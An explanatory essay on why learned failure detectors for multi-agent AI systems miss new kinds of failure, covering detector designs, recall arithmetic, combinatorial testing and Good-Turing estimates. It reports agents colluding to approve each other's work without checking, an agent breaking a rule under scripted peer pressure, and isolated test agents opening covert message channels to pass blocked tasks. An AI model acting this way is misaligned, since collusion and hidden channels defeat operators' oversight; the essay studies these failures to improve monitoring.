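# Why learned detectors miss new kinds of failure in multi-agent systems

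## What does it mean for a detector to miss a new kind of failure?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that act on each other through messages, shared tools or shared data. In current usage, an agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan a task, call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and continue from the results. In software work, typically one agent breaks the job into parts and others write and check the code. Such groups can fail even when every agent passes its own tests, and they produce far more text than people can read as it is produced. Operators therefore use monitors, which are programs that check the record of a run and raise an alarm when something looks wrong.

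Many of these monitors learn from recorded runs, so they are suited to catching failures that resemble the recorded ones. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. They are answering the objection that engineers should confine agents, with sandboxes and limits on what they can do, instead of watching them act. They reply that confinement depends on someone having predicted the failure. If they are right, a monitor that catches only familiar failures covers the ones that other defences already had the best chance of preventing.

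### Failures between agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures between agents into three broad kinds, based on whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share an objective but choose incompatible actions. In a small driving experiment, two versions of GPT-3.5 each chose how a car should react to an emergency vehicle. One had been trained to follow the American rule of pulling over to the right, the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either convention works when every driver follows it, so testing one model alone would not have revealed the failure.

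Conflict involves agents with different objectives. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for the others. Their example is GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. In the rest, the agents overused it until it collapsed.

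Agents collude when they jointly pursue an outcome that harms others or that their operator did not approve. In the German petrol market, the harm fell on drivers. Stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Agents acted without their operator's approval in a recent experiment by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang of Stanford and Georgia Tech, which the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita describes in *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*. Pairs of agents reviewed each other's work for a shared bonus. The rules let an agent accept its partner's result only after checking the complete log, but a cap on message length made it impossible to send one. Agents that obeyed therefore had to reject good work and go without the bonus. Across ten models, collusion appeared in 94% of the task sequences.

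These categories leave out failures caused by plain incompetence or security holes, which Hammond and colleagues deal with separately and which make up much of what goes wrong in practice. The categories are also much too coarse to build a detector on. Engineers work with narrower failure modes, such as "an agent queries the wrong metric", and a failure mode is only meaningful once someone has specified how finely failures are being divided.

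### From trace to alarm

A detector works from a trace, the record of who said and did what, in order, during one run. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) review 90 studies of these records in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. Depending on the logging tool, a trace may contain the calls to models and tools with their inputs and results, the messages and handoffs between agents, timestamps, costs, the reasons an agent gave for its plan, and the permissions it held. They caution that even a detailed log does not necessarily contain sufficient evidence. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that in most of the 95 failed multi-agent runs it examines, the trace already held evidence that would have stopped the run, while detection happened in only a third. The proportions are approximate because AI tools helped with the annotation, but they suggest that reading the trace is at least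 as much of a bottleneck as recording it.

Some monitors check a trace against rules that an engineer wrote beforehand. Wang and colleagues give the example of a check for agents stuck in a loop, which looks for repeated calls with nearly the same content and needs no examples of past failures. A learned detector is a model fitted to recorded traces. Engineers turn each trace into features, which are numbers such as word counts or, for an activation probe, readings from inside the language model. They attach labels if they have any, fit a function that gives each trace a score, and choose a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. A supervised detector is trained on labelled examples of both failures and normal runs, while an anomaly detector is trained only on normal runs and flags whatever departs from them.

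*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this recipe to language-model agents in general. It converts every step of a run into weighted word frequencies, and its only label is whether the run ended in success or failure. A recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from one step to the next, learns to estimate after each step how likely the run is to fail within a given number of further steps. Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only successful runs, held out for this purpose, so that about 10% of them would trigger an alarm. Whether a failed run scores above that threshold depends on what the network learned from earlier failures. On four benchmarks the alarm went off in 56.1% to 93.0% of failed runs. Each benchmark's runs were split into training and test sets, so these figures describe failures from the same pool as the training data.

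*EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector for multi-agent systems around a store of past failures. Only one of the detector's two parts contains any information about failure.

The other part is an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a vector. Similar pieces of reasoning should get nearby vectors. Zhang and colleagues train the encoder without failure labels. They vary the wording of a question, let the agents answer each version, and adjust the encoder until the resulting traces have nearby vectors. On 45 traces from nine questions, the better of two ready-made encoders retrieved only 22.2% of the matching traces among its first ten results.

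The store holds errors in a single agent's reasoning and whole failed traces whose cause is unknown. Each time an agent finishes its reasoning, EAGER compares the new vector with the stored agent-level errors. When all agents have finished, it compares the whole trace with the stored failed traces. If EAGER finds a match, it flags a failure, and the agents then reconsider their reasoning or their division of labour. If a user rejects the final answer, an automatic analysis and a human expert can look for the cause, and their finding goes into the store.

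Zhang and colleagues call the detection step anomaly detection, which is a little misleading. EAGER raises an alarm based on similarity to recorded failures, so it depends on examples, as supervised detectors do. It misses a failure unlike any in its store unless the new failure's vector happens to be close to an old one's. Someone then has to notice that the answer is wrong. EAGER can learn a new kind of failure, but only after missing its first occurrence.

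That trade-off may be a good one in a narrow system. Zhang and colleagues sorted the failed runs of three open-source systems by hand and found only three types of failure in each. In the system called RCLAgent, 53% of failures came from missing a critical trace, 42% from faulty metric queries, and 5% from running out of rounds. A list that short is easy to store, but it may be short because the sample was small. The published percentages are consistent with as few as 29, 19 and 39 failed runs, and a type that makes up one failure in a hundred would most likely not appear in samples of that size. EAGER's detection scores in the same three systems range from 74% to 86% on F1, a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Zhang and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and they give no separate score for failures of a type absent from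 the store.

### Rare, relocated, new

A novel failure mode is one with no examples in the data engineers used to build the detector. People often confuse it with two easier cases.

Suppose a detector for coding agents is trained on thousands of traces, and in exactly one of them two agents approve each other's work without reading it. This kind of failure is known but rare, and the detector may well miss the next instance because it has had too few examples to learn from. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019), a paper on image classification, describes a continuous spectrum from "head" classes, which have abundant examples, through "tail" classes, which have few, to "open" classes, which have none. The detector can still learn something from one example, and more examples of the same kind should help.

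Suppose instead that the training data contain plenty of these approval pacts, and the next one turns up among agents that query databases. This is a known kind of failure in a new setting, an example of covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, illustrate it with a vision system that learned to recognise cars by day and has to work at night. The correct label is still "car", but the system may be less accurate.

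When the same vision system is shown a bicycle, it has no label for that category. This is semantic shift, and it corresponds to a new kind of failure. For the coding agents, an example might be a group that exhausts a shared computing budget when no trace in the training data shows anything similar. Collecting more data from the old source or varying the settings in which the old failures occur can't be relied on to fix this, because no one can gather examples of a failure that hasn't been seen yet.

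Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for any input drawn from a different distribution than the training data, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts both covariate and semantic shift as distribution shift. A good result on "out-of-distribution" traces may therefore involve only old kinds of failure in new surroundings, which would be weak evidence that the detector can catch new kinds.

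Whether a failure counts as new depends on how finely failures are classified. In Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment, agents reached their pacts in different ways. According to Rzeczpospolita, Gemini-3.7-Flash mostly negotiated them openly in the chat, whereas two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tended to arrive at the same violation separately, without any stated agreement. Both cases are one failure mode if classified as "approval without evidence", but two if classified by mechanism, and a detector that relies on the wording of the negotiation would find no negotiation in the silent case. If failures are sorted only into Hammond and colleagues' three kinds, miscoordination, conflict and collusion, one recorded example of each would make every later case "known", which doesn't help the detector. Any figure for how many failures are new therefore has to specify the level of detail used to classify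 them.

### Counting the misses

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 traces, 100 of which are failures. The invented counts below are enough to define the usual measures.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of known kinds | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Failures of new kinds | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| All failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal traces | 90 | 810 | 900 |

A false negative is a failure that raises no alarm, and there are 20 of them in the table. Recall is the share of failures that raise an alarm, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal traces that raise an alarm, here 90 out of 900, or 0.10. Recall should be read alongside the false-alarm rate, because a detector that raises an alarm on every trace has a recall of 1.0. The detector in the table catches 4 of 20 new failures, a recall of 0.20. Raising alarms at random on a tenth of all traces would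 catch about a tenth of the new failures, so the detector's recall on them is twice what chance would give.

Both measures change with the threshold. To compare detectors without fixing one, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores above a randomly chosen normal trace, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Wang, Vaze and Han describe its use as standard practice in research on unfamiliar inputs. Calculating AUROC properly requires the individual scores, but treating the alarm as a score with two values gives a rough figure, which is the average of recall and the share of normal traces that raise no alarm. Combining all failures in the table gives (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85, even though the figure is 0.925 for known kinds alone and 0.55, barely above chance, for new kinds alone.

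The mixing follows a simple rule. Write q for the share of failures that are of new kinds. At any fixed threshold,

overall recall = (1 − q) × recall on known kinds + q × recall on new kinds.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for every detector. In the table, q, the share of failures that are new, is 0.2, so overall recall is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80, as before. If the two recalls stay at 0.95 and 0.20, overall recall is 0.91 when q is 0.05 and 0.575 when q is 0.5. Each increase of ten percentage points in q lowers overall recall by 7.5 points.

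The make-up of the misses changes faster than the overall detection rate. At q = 0.05, new kinds account for one failure in twenty but 46% of the misses. At q = 0.5, they account for 94% of the misses. An operator who looks only at the overall rate of 0.91 at q = 0.05 could think the detector is working well, even though it misses four out of five failures of new kinds.

Redrawing the categories does not change how many failures the detector catches. If someone files the 20 new failures in the table under a broad existing heading, q falls to zero and recall on "known" kinds falls from 0.95 to 0.80, but the detector still catches the same 80 failures. The categories do affect whether anyone can see where the misses are.

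The claim that learned detectors miss new kinds of failure in multi-agent systems, and that this is a serious weakness, therefore needs separate evidence that q is large and that recall on new kinds is low. If q is near zero, even a detector that misses every new kind of failure loses little on average. The formula counts every failure equally, though, so this average understates the loss if the few new failures do far more damage than the old ones. The size of q would hardly matter if recall on new kinds were close to 0.95.

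In statistics, q corresponds to the missing mass, the probability that the next observation is of a kind not yet observed. Zhang and colleagues in effect argue that q is small, but only for a specific system with fixed task types and a stable order of calls between agents. They describe failures in general-purpose systems as unpredictable and highly variable. In their own data, RCLAgent and SWE-Agent, two of the three systems they examined, have no failure type in common, so q would start at 1 if a store filled entirely from one were used on the other.

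## How many ways can a group of agents interact?

A group of agents can do far more things than anyone could test or record. This is much weaker evidence than it seems that the next failure will probably be one nobody has seen, and therefore that q, the share of failures that are of new kinds, must be large.

### Counting sequences and subgroups

*Debugging multi-agent AI*, a blog post by a developer at Sentry, which sells monitoring software, gives the example of three agents with five tools each. If one agent acts at a time and each action is a single tool call, every step offers 3 × 5 = 15 possible actions. Two steps allow 15 × 15 = 225 sequences, and ten steps allow 15^10, or about 5.8 × 10^11. Trying them all at one run per second would take about 18,000 years. A single agent with five tools has only 5^10 sequences over ten steps, a little under ten million, which would take less than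 four months. The count for three agents is 3^10 times larger because any of the three can act at each step. If all three act at every step, each step has 5^3 = 125 possible combinations, and the count rises to 125^10, about 9 × 10^20.

A separate count is the number of subgroups of two or more agents that could act together. Each of the n agents is either in a subgroup or out of it, which gives 2^n possible subgroups. Removing the empty subgroup and the n subgroups of one agent leaves 2^n − n − 1.

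| Agents | Pairs | Subgroups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 10^15 |

An operator worried about collusion usually can't say in advance which subgroup to watch, and a test that works for a named subgroup may not work when it has to search all of them. But the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of subgroups. If harmful groups tend to be pairs, an operator of 50 agents has 1,225 candidates to consider, which is manageable.

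Neither count includes what the agents write to each other. In the Sentry developer's own system, one agent argued for a technical proposal, another argued against it, and a third weighed their briefs. The third agent's analyses kept leaning to one side. The developer found that searches by the agent arguing against the proposal were returning one generic result, while searches by the agent arguing for it returned three or four solid facts. A list of tool calls could look the same whether or not the evidence was balanced.

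Allowing ten different messages at each step multiplies the 15^10 sequences by 10^10. A shared notepad with 20 yes-or-no entries can start a run in about a million different states. Running each of the three agents on either of two model versions multiplies the total by eight. Even if each agent performs ten steps in a fixed order, the 30 steps can reach a shared database in 30!/(10!)^3 different orders, about 5.6 × 10^12, depending on timing.

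### Most of the differences may not matter

The strongest objection is that most of these sequences are equivalent for safety. When two agents each read a file, for example, the order usually doesn't matter. If a failure happens whenever one agent deletes a table before another has backed it up, only the order of those two actions matters, and a tester needs one run with the wrong order instead of billions of runs. More generally, a fault may depend on a combination of only a few factors, even in a system with many.

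Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found good evidence for this in conventional software. They analysed 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large distributed system for gathering and storing scientific data at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. For each failure, they counted the conditions that must hold together to trigger it. A microwave oven that fails only with the power on high and the timer at 20 minutes has two such conditions. They compared the NASA reports with earlier data on recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. No failure in any of these needed more than six conditions.

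Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the cumulative percentages and add a set of network security failures:

| Conditions needed, at most | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
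| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

These figures have some weaknesses. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls gave enough information to count the conditions, and the rest may include the failures that were hardest to pin down. In the browser and server data, by contrast, analysts probably counted too many conditions, because unclear reports led them to include some that may not have been necessary. The table also covers only failures that somebody found. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out that as engineers remove the easy faults, the remaining ones may need more conditions. Even so, the steep pattern is hard to dismiss, because it appears in five quite different sets of failures.

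### Testing many combinations in one run

If the pattern holds, testers need to cover far fewer combinations. A system with 20 settings and four possible values for each has 4^20 full combinations, or about 10^12. A tester who assumes that no failure depends on more than four settings needs to cover only the four-way combinations. There are 4,845 ways to choose four settings and 4^4 = 256 ways to assign their values, for a total of 1,240,320. For pairs, the total is 190 × 16 = 3,040.

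The number of runs is smaller again, because every run fixes all 20 settings and therefore tests 4,845 four-way combinations at once. A covering array is a list of runs chosen so that every combination of a given size appears in at least one of them. NIST gives a small example with four two-valued settings, shown here with labels that suit a group of agents:

| Run | Model | Memory | Reviewer | Tools |
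|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | empty | off | read only |
| 2 | old | full | on | read and write |
| 3 | new | empty | on | read and write |
| 4 | new | full | off | read and write |
| 5 | new | full | on | read only |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. Five runs therefore cover all 24 pairs, while testing every combination would take 16 runs. A failure that needs the new model and a full memory will show up in runs 4 and 5. A failure that needs the new model, an empty memory and no reviewer won't show up, because no run combines those three values.

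With 20 settings of four values each, there are 1,240,320 four-way combinations. Each run covers 4,845 of them, so covering them all takes at least 256 runs. Runs overlap, so the actual minimum is higher, but it is still far below 10^12. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array of 13,390 runs that covers every four-way combination for 140 settings with six values each. Deleting 120 of those settings and merging the two surplus values into the other four would leave a valid array for the smaller system, so 13,390 runs are enough, and an automated test suite could do that many.

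### Do language agents fit the pattern?

In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues limited their argument to software whose variables have a small set of discrete values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Language agents don't meet either condition very well.

The main input to a language agent is text, which has no short list of possible values. When an input to ordinary software has a large range, testers sort its values into classes, so that all the values in a class should have the same effect. In the 2010 guide's example of an office access system, 4:00 am and 7:03 am belong to one class because the specification treats all times before 9 am alike. No specification lists which messages a language model will treat alike, and a tester who guesses wrong will leave gaps in the array without knowing it.

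Kuhn and colleagues suggest in the guide that faults in ordinary software may need so few conditions because programs contain few complicated branching points. Among 7,685 branching and looping conditions in avionics software, 74% involved a single variable and 99% involved four or fewer. This can't be the whole explanation, since most of the failure data show more complex interactions than that. It also applies only to code that people write in explicit branches, and a neural network doesn't make its decisions that way. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, describes the few-factor pattern as an assumption of combinatorial testing and treats predicting a model's behaviour under larger combinations as an open challenge.

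The dependence on history also makes testing harder in practice, because agents choose their later steps in response to the earlier ones. A tester can't normally dictate an agent's seventh action the way they can flip a switch on a control panel. If the ten steps in the opening example were settings the tester could choose, with 15 values each, covering all four-way combinations would take at least 15^4 = 50,625 runs. Some failures may also depend on something that accumulates over a run, such as repeated refusals, instead of on what happens at particular steps. The 2010 guide covers arrays that test different orders of events, which help when the tester controls the events.

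Language agents can also behave differently when a tester repeats the same run, because models usually generate text partly at random. If the right combination of settings triggers a failure only 5% of the time, one run has a 95% chance of missing it, and the tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These repeats multiply the number of runs needed for every row in a covering array.

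A covering array gives no assurance about a factor that isn't in it, even if a failure depends on that factor alone. For example, a designer may list the message channels between agents and test every pair, but overlook that agents with write access to a shared folder can leave notes for each other in file names. Something similar happened in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, when supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

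A run that triggers a failure is useful only if someone recognises the failure. Kuhn and colleagues call the lack of a known correct result the most glaring difficulty in combinatorial testing. This difficulty is worse for multi-agent systems. *FLARE* (2026), a study of automated testing for these systems, notes that their outputs are open-ended and must be checked for meaning.

Still, the objection has some merit. Model versions, permissions, time limits and tool settings form a fixed list, and covering arrays suit them well. Some failures of language agents also look simple in hindsight. The two driving models that blocked an emergency vehicle failed because of one pairing of conventions, which a test of every pair would have exposed. The lopsided analyses in Sentry's example came from one weak search. These few convenient cases can't establish that agent failures generally depend on few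 factors, but they make it harder to argue from the size of the space alone.

### An older case: telephone features

Since long before language models, telephone engineers have dealt with features that work separately but fail when combined. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) reviews the problem. A feature is an added function such as call forwarding, and different developers usually build features at different times and test them in isolation. Suppose Alice's phone blocks outgoing calls to Carl, and Bob's phone forwards calls to Carl when Bob is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is on the line, the network must either forward the call, which defeats Alice's block, or not forward it, which defeats Bob's forwarding, even though each feature works correctly on its own. A group of agents could fail in the same way if one agent, barred from sending data outside the company,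 passes the data to another agent whose job is to forward it.

Such clashes are common even in small collections. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examined eight ordinary telephone features at the research company Bellcore. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had at least one specified interaction, for a total of 37 interactions. The network already had rules to resolve many of them, so the figure isn't a failure rate, but it does show that interaction can be the norm among separately designed parts.

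The telephone case partly supports the few-factor objection, since each of these clashes involves two features and a handful of circumstances. But the small number of factors didn't make the problem easy. Calder and colleagues describe a "combinatorial explosion" of scenarios as features multiply, and conclude that neither manual inspection nor simple testing is generally tractable. Features may become active at different stages of a call and in different parts of the network. Many researchers therefore favoured a quick filter that discards unlikely combinations before a more demanding analysis of the rest. The filter's weakness is that someone must judge in advance which combinations are unlikely.

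Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that groups of AI agents generate entirely new categories of failure. By "new" they mean absent from single agents, so a detector trained on multi-agent traces might still have plenty of examples. Their list of the most important failure modes has only six entries, including agents reinforcing each other's errors and agents built on similar models failing on the same inputs. The list is short partly because its categories are broad, but it shows that a system can have an astronomical number of possible runs and still have a short list of kinds of failure.

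Nobody can test everything a group of agents might do, and a detector's training data will always leave out almost all possible runs. New kinds of failure could still be rare. A well-shuffled pack of cards is almost certainly in an order that no pack has ever been in before, yet card players don't keep running into new kinds of problem. The number of possible runs doesn't determine how likely each one is. If agents spend nearly all their time on a few hundred familiar paths, q could be small even in a space of 10^12 sequences, but it could stay large for years if every change of model, tool or task sends them down paths with different faults. Finding out which is the case requires records of actual failures over time.

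## How often is the next failure of a kind not seen before?

An operator can estimate q, the share of failures that are of new kinds, from a log of past failures. Suppose the operator has sorted 200 failures into kinds, and 12 of those kinds occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of q is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. Here it is 12/200, so the next failure has about a 6% chance of being of a kind not yet in the log. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

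### Why kinds seen once matter

We can see why this works by treating each of the 200 failures in the log as if it came last. Its kind would have been new at that point only if no other failure in the log shares it, which is true in exactly 12 of the 200 cases. Kinds seen more than once don't add to the estimate, because removing one example still leaves another.

The algebra gives the same result. Let p_i be the probability that a failure is of kind i, and let N be the number of failures, each drawn independently. Kind i is absent from the log with probability (1 − p_i)^N, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^N over all kinds. Kind i appears exactly once with probability N p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1). Summing this over all kinds and dividing by N gives the estimate's expected value, the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1), which is the expected missing mass for a log one failure shorter.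 The estimate is therefore too high on average, but by less than 1/N, which is half a percentage point here. The operator doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is to use the estimate.

The estimate is rough when the counts are small. Chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 kinds seen once instead of 12, which would have made the estimate 4% or 8%. The estimate also assumes that every failure was equally likely to have come last, which is often untrue in groups of AI agents.

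Marcel Böhme brought this approach to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as the discovery of species. A fuzzer, a program that feeds large numbers of generated inputs to other software, corresponds to a field biologist. Each input belongs to one or more species, and the species seen only once help estimate how likely the next input is to reveal a new one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies this to rare failures. If a long series of tests has found no errors, any input that exposed one would belong to a new species, so the chance of an error on the next input can't exceed the chance of a new species.

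An operator could apply this estimate to all traces, including those of normal runs, as long as the sorting separates failing runs from normal ones. If 50 kinds appeared only once in 100,000 traces, the chance that the next run is a failure of a kind not yet recorded would be at most about 0.05%.

### The same log, sorted more finely

Suppose a second engineer sorts the same 200 failures by which agent made the error, which tool it was calling and how the error reached the final answer. Now 110 kinds occur exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind rises from 6% to 110/200, or 55%. Both sortings are valid, and the higher estimate is no more alarming than the lower one until someone measures how many of these new failures the detector catches.

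Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.95 on known kinds of failure and 0.20 on new ones, both measured with the coarse sorting. About 6 of the next 100 failures are of new kinds, so the detector catches 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.20, or about 90.5% of the total. With the fine sorting, 55 of the same 100 failures are new, consisting of the original 6 and 49 variants of familiar kinds. If the detector still catches 95% of those variants, its recall on the 55 is (6 × 0.20 + 49 × 0.95)/55, or about 0.87. Combining the 55% with the recall of 0.20 would give an overall recall of only 54%, far below the correct 90.5%.

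It is useful to treat two failures as the same kind if training a detector on one enables it to catch the other. An engineer can test whether a suspected kind is distinct by removing every example of it from the training data, retraining, and checking whether recall on it drops. If recall doesn't drop, the distinction makes no difference for that detector, even if it looks obvious to a person. Engineers may therefore need to sort the same log differently for a detector that reads the wording of messages and one that counts tool calls.

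People and language models grouped the failures in the published lists by judging which looked alike, not by running such tests, so counts based on the lists are only a proxy for the counts an operator needs.

### Do a few kinds cover most failures?

The best-known list is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Cemri, Pan and colleagues drew its categories from 150 traces produced by five frameworks (toolkits for building groups of agents), continuing until no new failure modes appeared. MAST has 14 modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, such as agents repeating completed steps; breakdowns between agents, such as one ignoring another's input; and failures to check the work properly.

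Cemri and colleagues then had a language model label a larger set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The model chose from a list of 14 failure modes, so at most 14 could appear exactly once, and a Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass from these labels could not exceed 14/1,642, or 0.9%. Such a low estimate would mean very little, because the model had no way to label a failure as a fifteenth mode.

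The earlier stage is better evidence, because the researchers were then free to add modes. New ones did stop appearing, but 150 traces is a small sample for judging how often they occur. If the last 50 brought no new modes, for example, the true rate could still have been one in every 17 traces, since that rate would produce 50 traces without a new mode about 5% of the time. Cemri and colleagues also tried the list on two systems they hadn't used to build it, and they don't claim that it covers every failure.

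*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three of its own case studies with MAST. Two clearly fit MAST's categories. In the third, the agents' attempt to reach consensus pulled them towards a midpoint, which doesn't fit cleanly into any single MAST failure mode. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) is more informative because it shows how the list of failure kinds grew with the amount of data. The researchers ran groups of agents on tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and general question answering. In most tasks, the agents first answered separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than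 one round. Language models summarised these failures and suggested labels, which the researchers merged into 26 fine categories under six broad ones.

Two fine-grained categories were much more common than most. In 62% of the failed runs, the agents kept to a wrong framing even after a correction or a competing view appeared. In 60%, they agreed too early without checking the answer. These groups overlap because a run could have several labels.

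Pitre and colleagues also drew random samples of the failed runs and counted how many categories each sample contained. Fifty runs were enough to find all six broad categories. The table shows their percentages for the fine categories as counts and adds the rate at which new fine categories appeared.

| Failed runs sampled | Fine categories found, out of 26 | New categories per 1,000 additional runs |
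|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.0 | – |
| 200 | 23.9 | 19 |
| 500 | 24.8 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 25.8 | 0.7 |
| 3,211 | 26 | 0.2 |

An operator who had recorded 200 such failures would therefore expect to meet a new category in only about one of the next 300. The missing categories were also rare. For example, agents misread a tool's output in just 14 of the 3,211 runs, so a random sample of 200 would miss this category about 41% of the time.

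These rates are probably too low because of how the researchers built the list. They merged near-duplicates, grouped the leftover labels into clusters, and added a category where a cluster showed a coherent new type of failure. A problem that occurs only once is unlikely to become a category this way, and tends to be merged into an existing one or dropped. Good-Turing relies entirely on the kinds seen once, so losing them lowers the estimate.

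A check with human annotators avoids part of this problem. Three people described what had gone wrong in each of 200 failed runs before they saw any of the categories. Of the errors they described, 98.1% fit a broad category and 93.4% fit a fine one. The 6.6% that fit no fine category may be the closest available figure to a measured q for groups of language agents. It is imperfect because the 200 runs came from the same experiments as the taxonomy, and because a detector might catch some or all of those errors anyway.

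### What happens when the system changes?

These figures come from pooled experiments, where the order of the failures doesn't matter, but an operator sees failures one after another while the models, tools and tasks keep changing.

The task has a large effect on which failures are common. On the finance questions, Pitre and colleagues found calculation or representation errors in 25.9% of failures, compared with 2.7% elsewhere. On one set of coding tasks, agents mishandled edge cases in 27.9% of failures, compared with 3.0% elsewhere. The number of agents matters too. In groups of seven, an agent gave no answer and the group failed to recover in 37.3% of failures, compared with 20.9% in groups of other sizes.

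Larger groups didn't necessarily attempt the same questions as smaller ones, so Pitre and colleagues also compared runs that differed in only one design choice. The most common failures, premature agreement and persistent wrong framing, did not change detectably with team size, assigned roles, hierarchy or choice of model. Going from three agents to seven did make reasoning errors less common, but groups more often stalled after an agent gave no answer, and more often overrode a minority that was right. Cemri and colleagues also found that the mix of failures varied across frameworks and models.

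A different mix of failures doesn't necessarily include new kinds. Two hundred failures from the tasks outside finance would contain about five calculation errors on average, so a detector trained on them would have a few examples of the kind of error found in finance.

New partners can bring failures that are absent from the old data. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people or organisations and keep their own information private. MAST came from systems in which agents share a workspace and a common coordinator. Two failure modes in the paper's taxonomy, "wording-driven discovery" and "undiscovered capability", have no MAST equivalent. Three MAST modes, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, don't arise when each agent holds its own context.

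A Good-Turing estimate does not account for faults that first appear after the log was collected. Suppose the operator with the 6% estimate connects its agents to those of other companies, and 30% of failures now come from faults that did not exist before. The next failure is new with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.06, or about 34%, but the estimate from the old log is still 6%. If the next 20 failures include six of different kinds from the new faults and 14 repeats of common kinds, the estimate from the combined log rises only to 18/220, or about 8%.

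A dated record of failures would be more reliable. For each one, the operator would note whether the detector's training data already included that kind when the failure happened. The share of failures whose kind was not included is q. It cannot be measured this way from the MAST traces or Pitre and colleagues' runs, because they are collections of experiments and not the history of one working system.

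Some changes are unplanned. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) notes that systems that learn to organise their own agents can settle on different patterns of collaboration, partly because of randomness in training. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that deployed predictions can change later data. A detector could have this effect too, because if engineers fix the faults behind its alarms, a growing share of the remaining failures will be of kinds it doesn't catch.

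Agents also react to each other. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment at the security company Check Point in which an agent needed a file from a folder it was instructed not to open. Before each step, the agent read a shared board of updates that the researchers had scripted for ten teammates. When four teammates promised to obey the rule and then reported breaking it, the agent opened the folder in 74% of runs. The rate was 98% when eight did so and 44% when none did. The agent was less likely to break the rule when teammates openly argued for breaking it.

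Check Point sells security products for AI agents, and the researchers tuned the scenario so that the agent started out undecided. The exact percentages may not carry over to other settings. But if one violation makes the next more likely, Good-Turing's assumption that failures are independent draws does not hold. These failures are also hard to classify from a single agent's log. In more than 400 violations after a reversal, the agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as its reason, so an annotator who couldn't see the shared board would probably record simple disobedience.

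Böhme describes a related problem in software testing. Some fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones, and this can cause surges of new species. A group of agents that shares its discoveries can cause similar surges, as an incident at OpenAI showed in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into target programs. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They all had access to an internal store of software packages, and they found they could use it to leave messages for one another.

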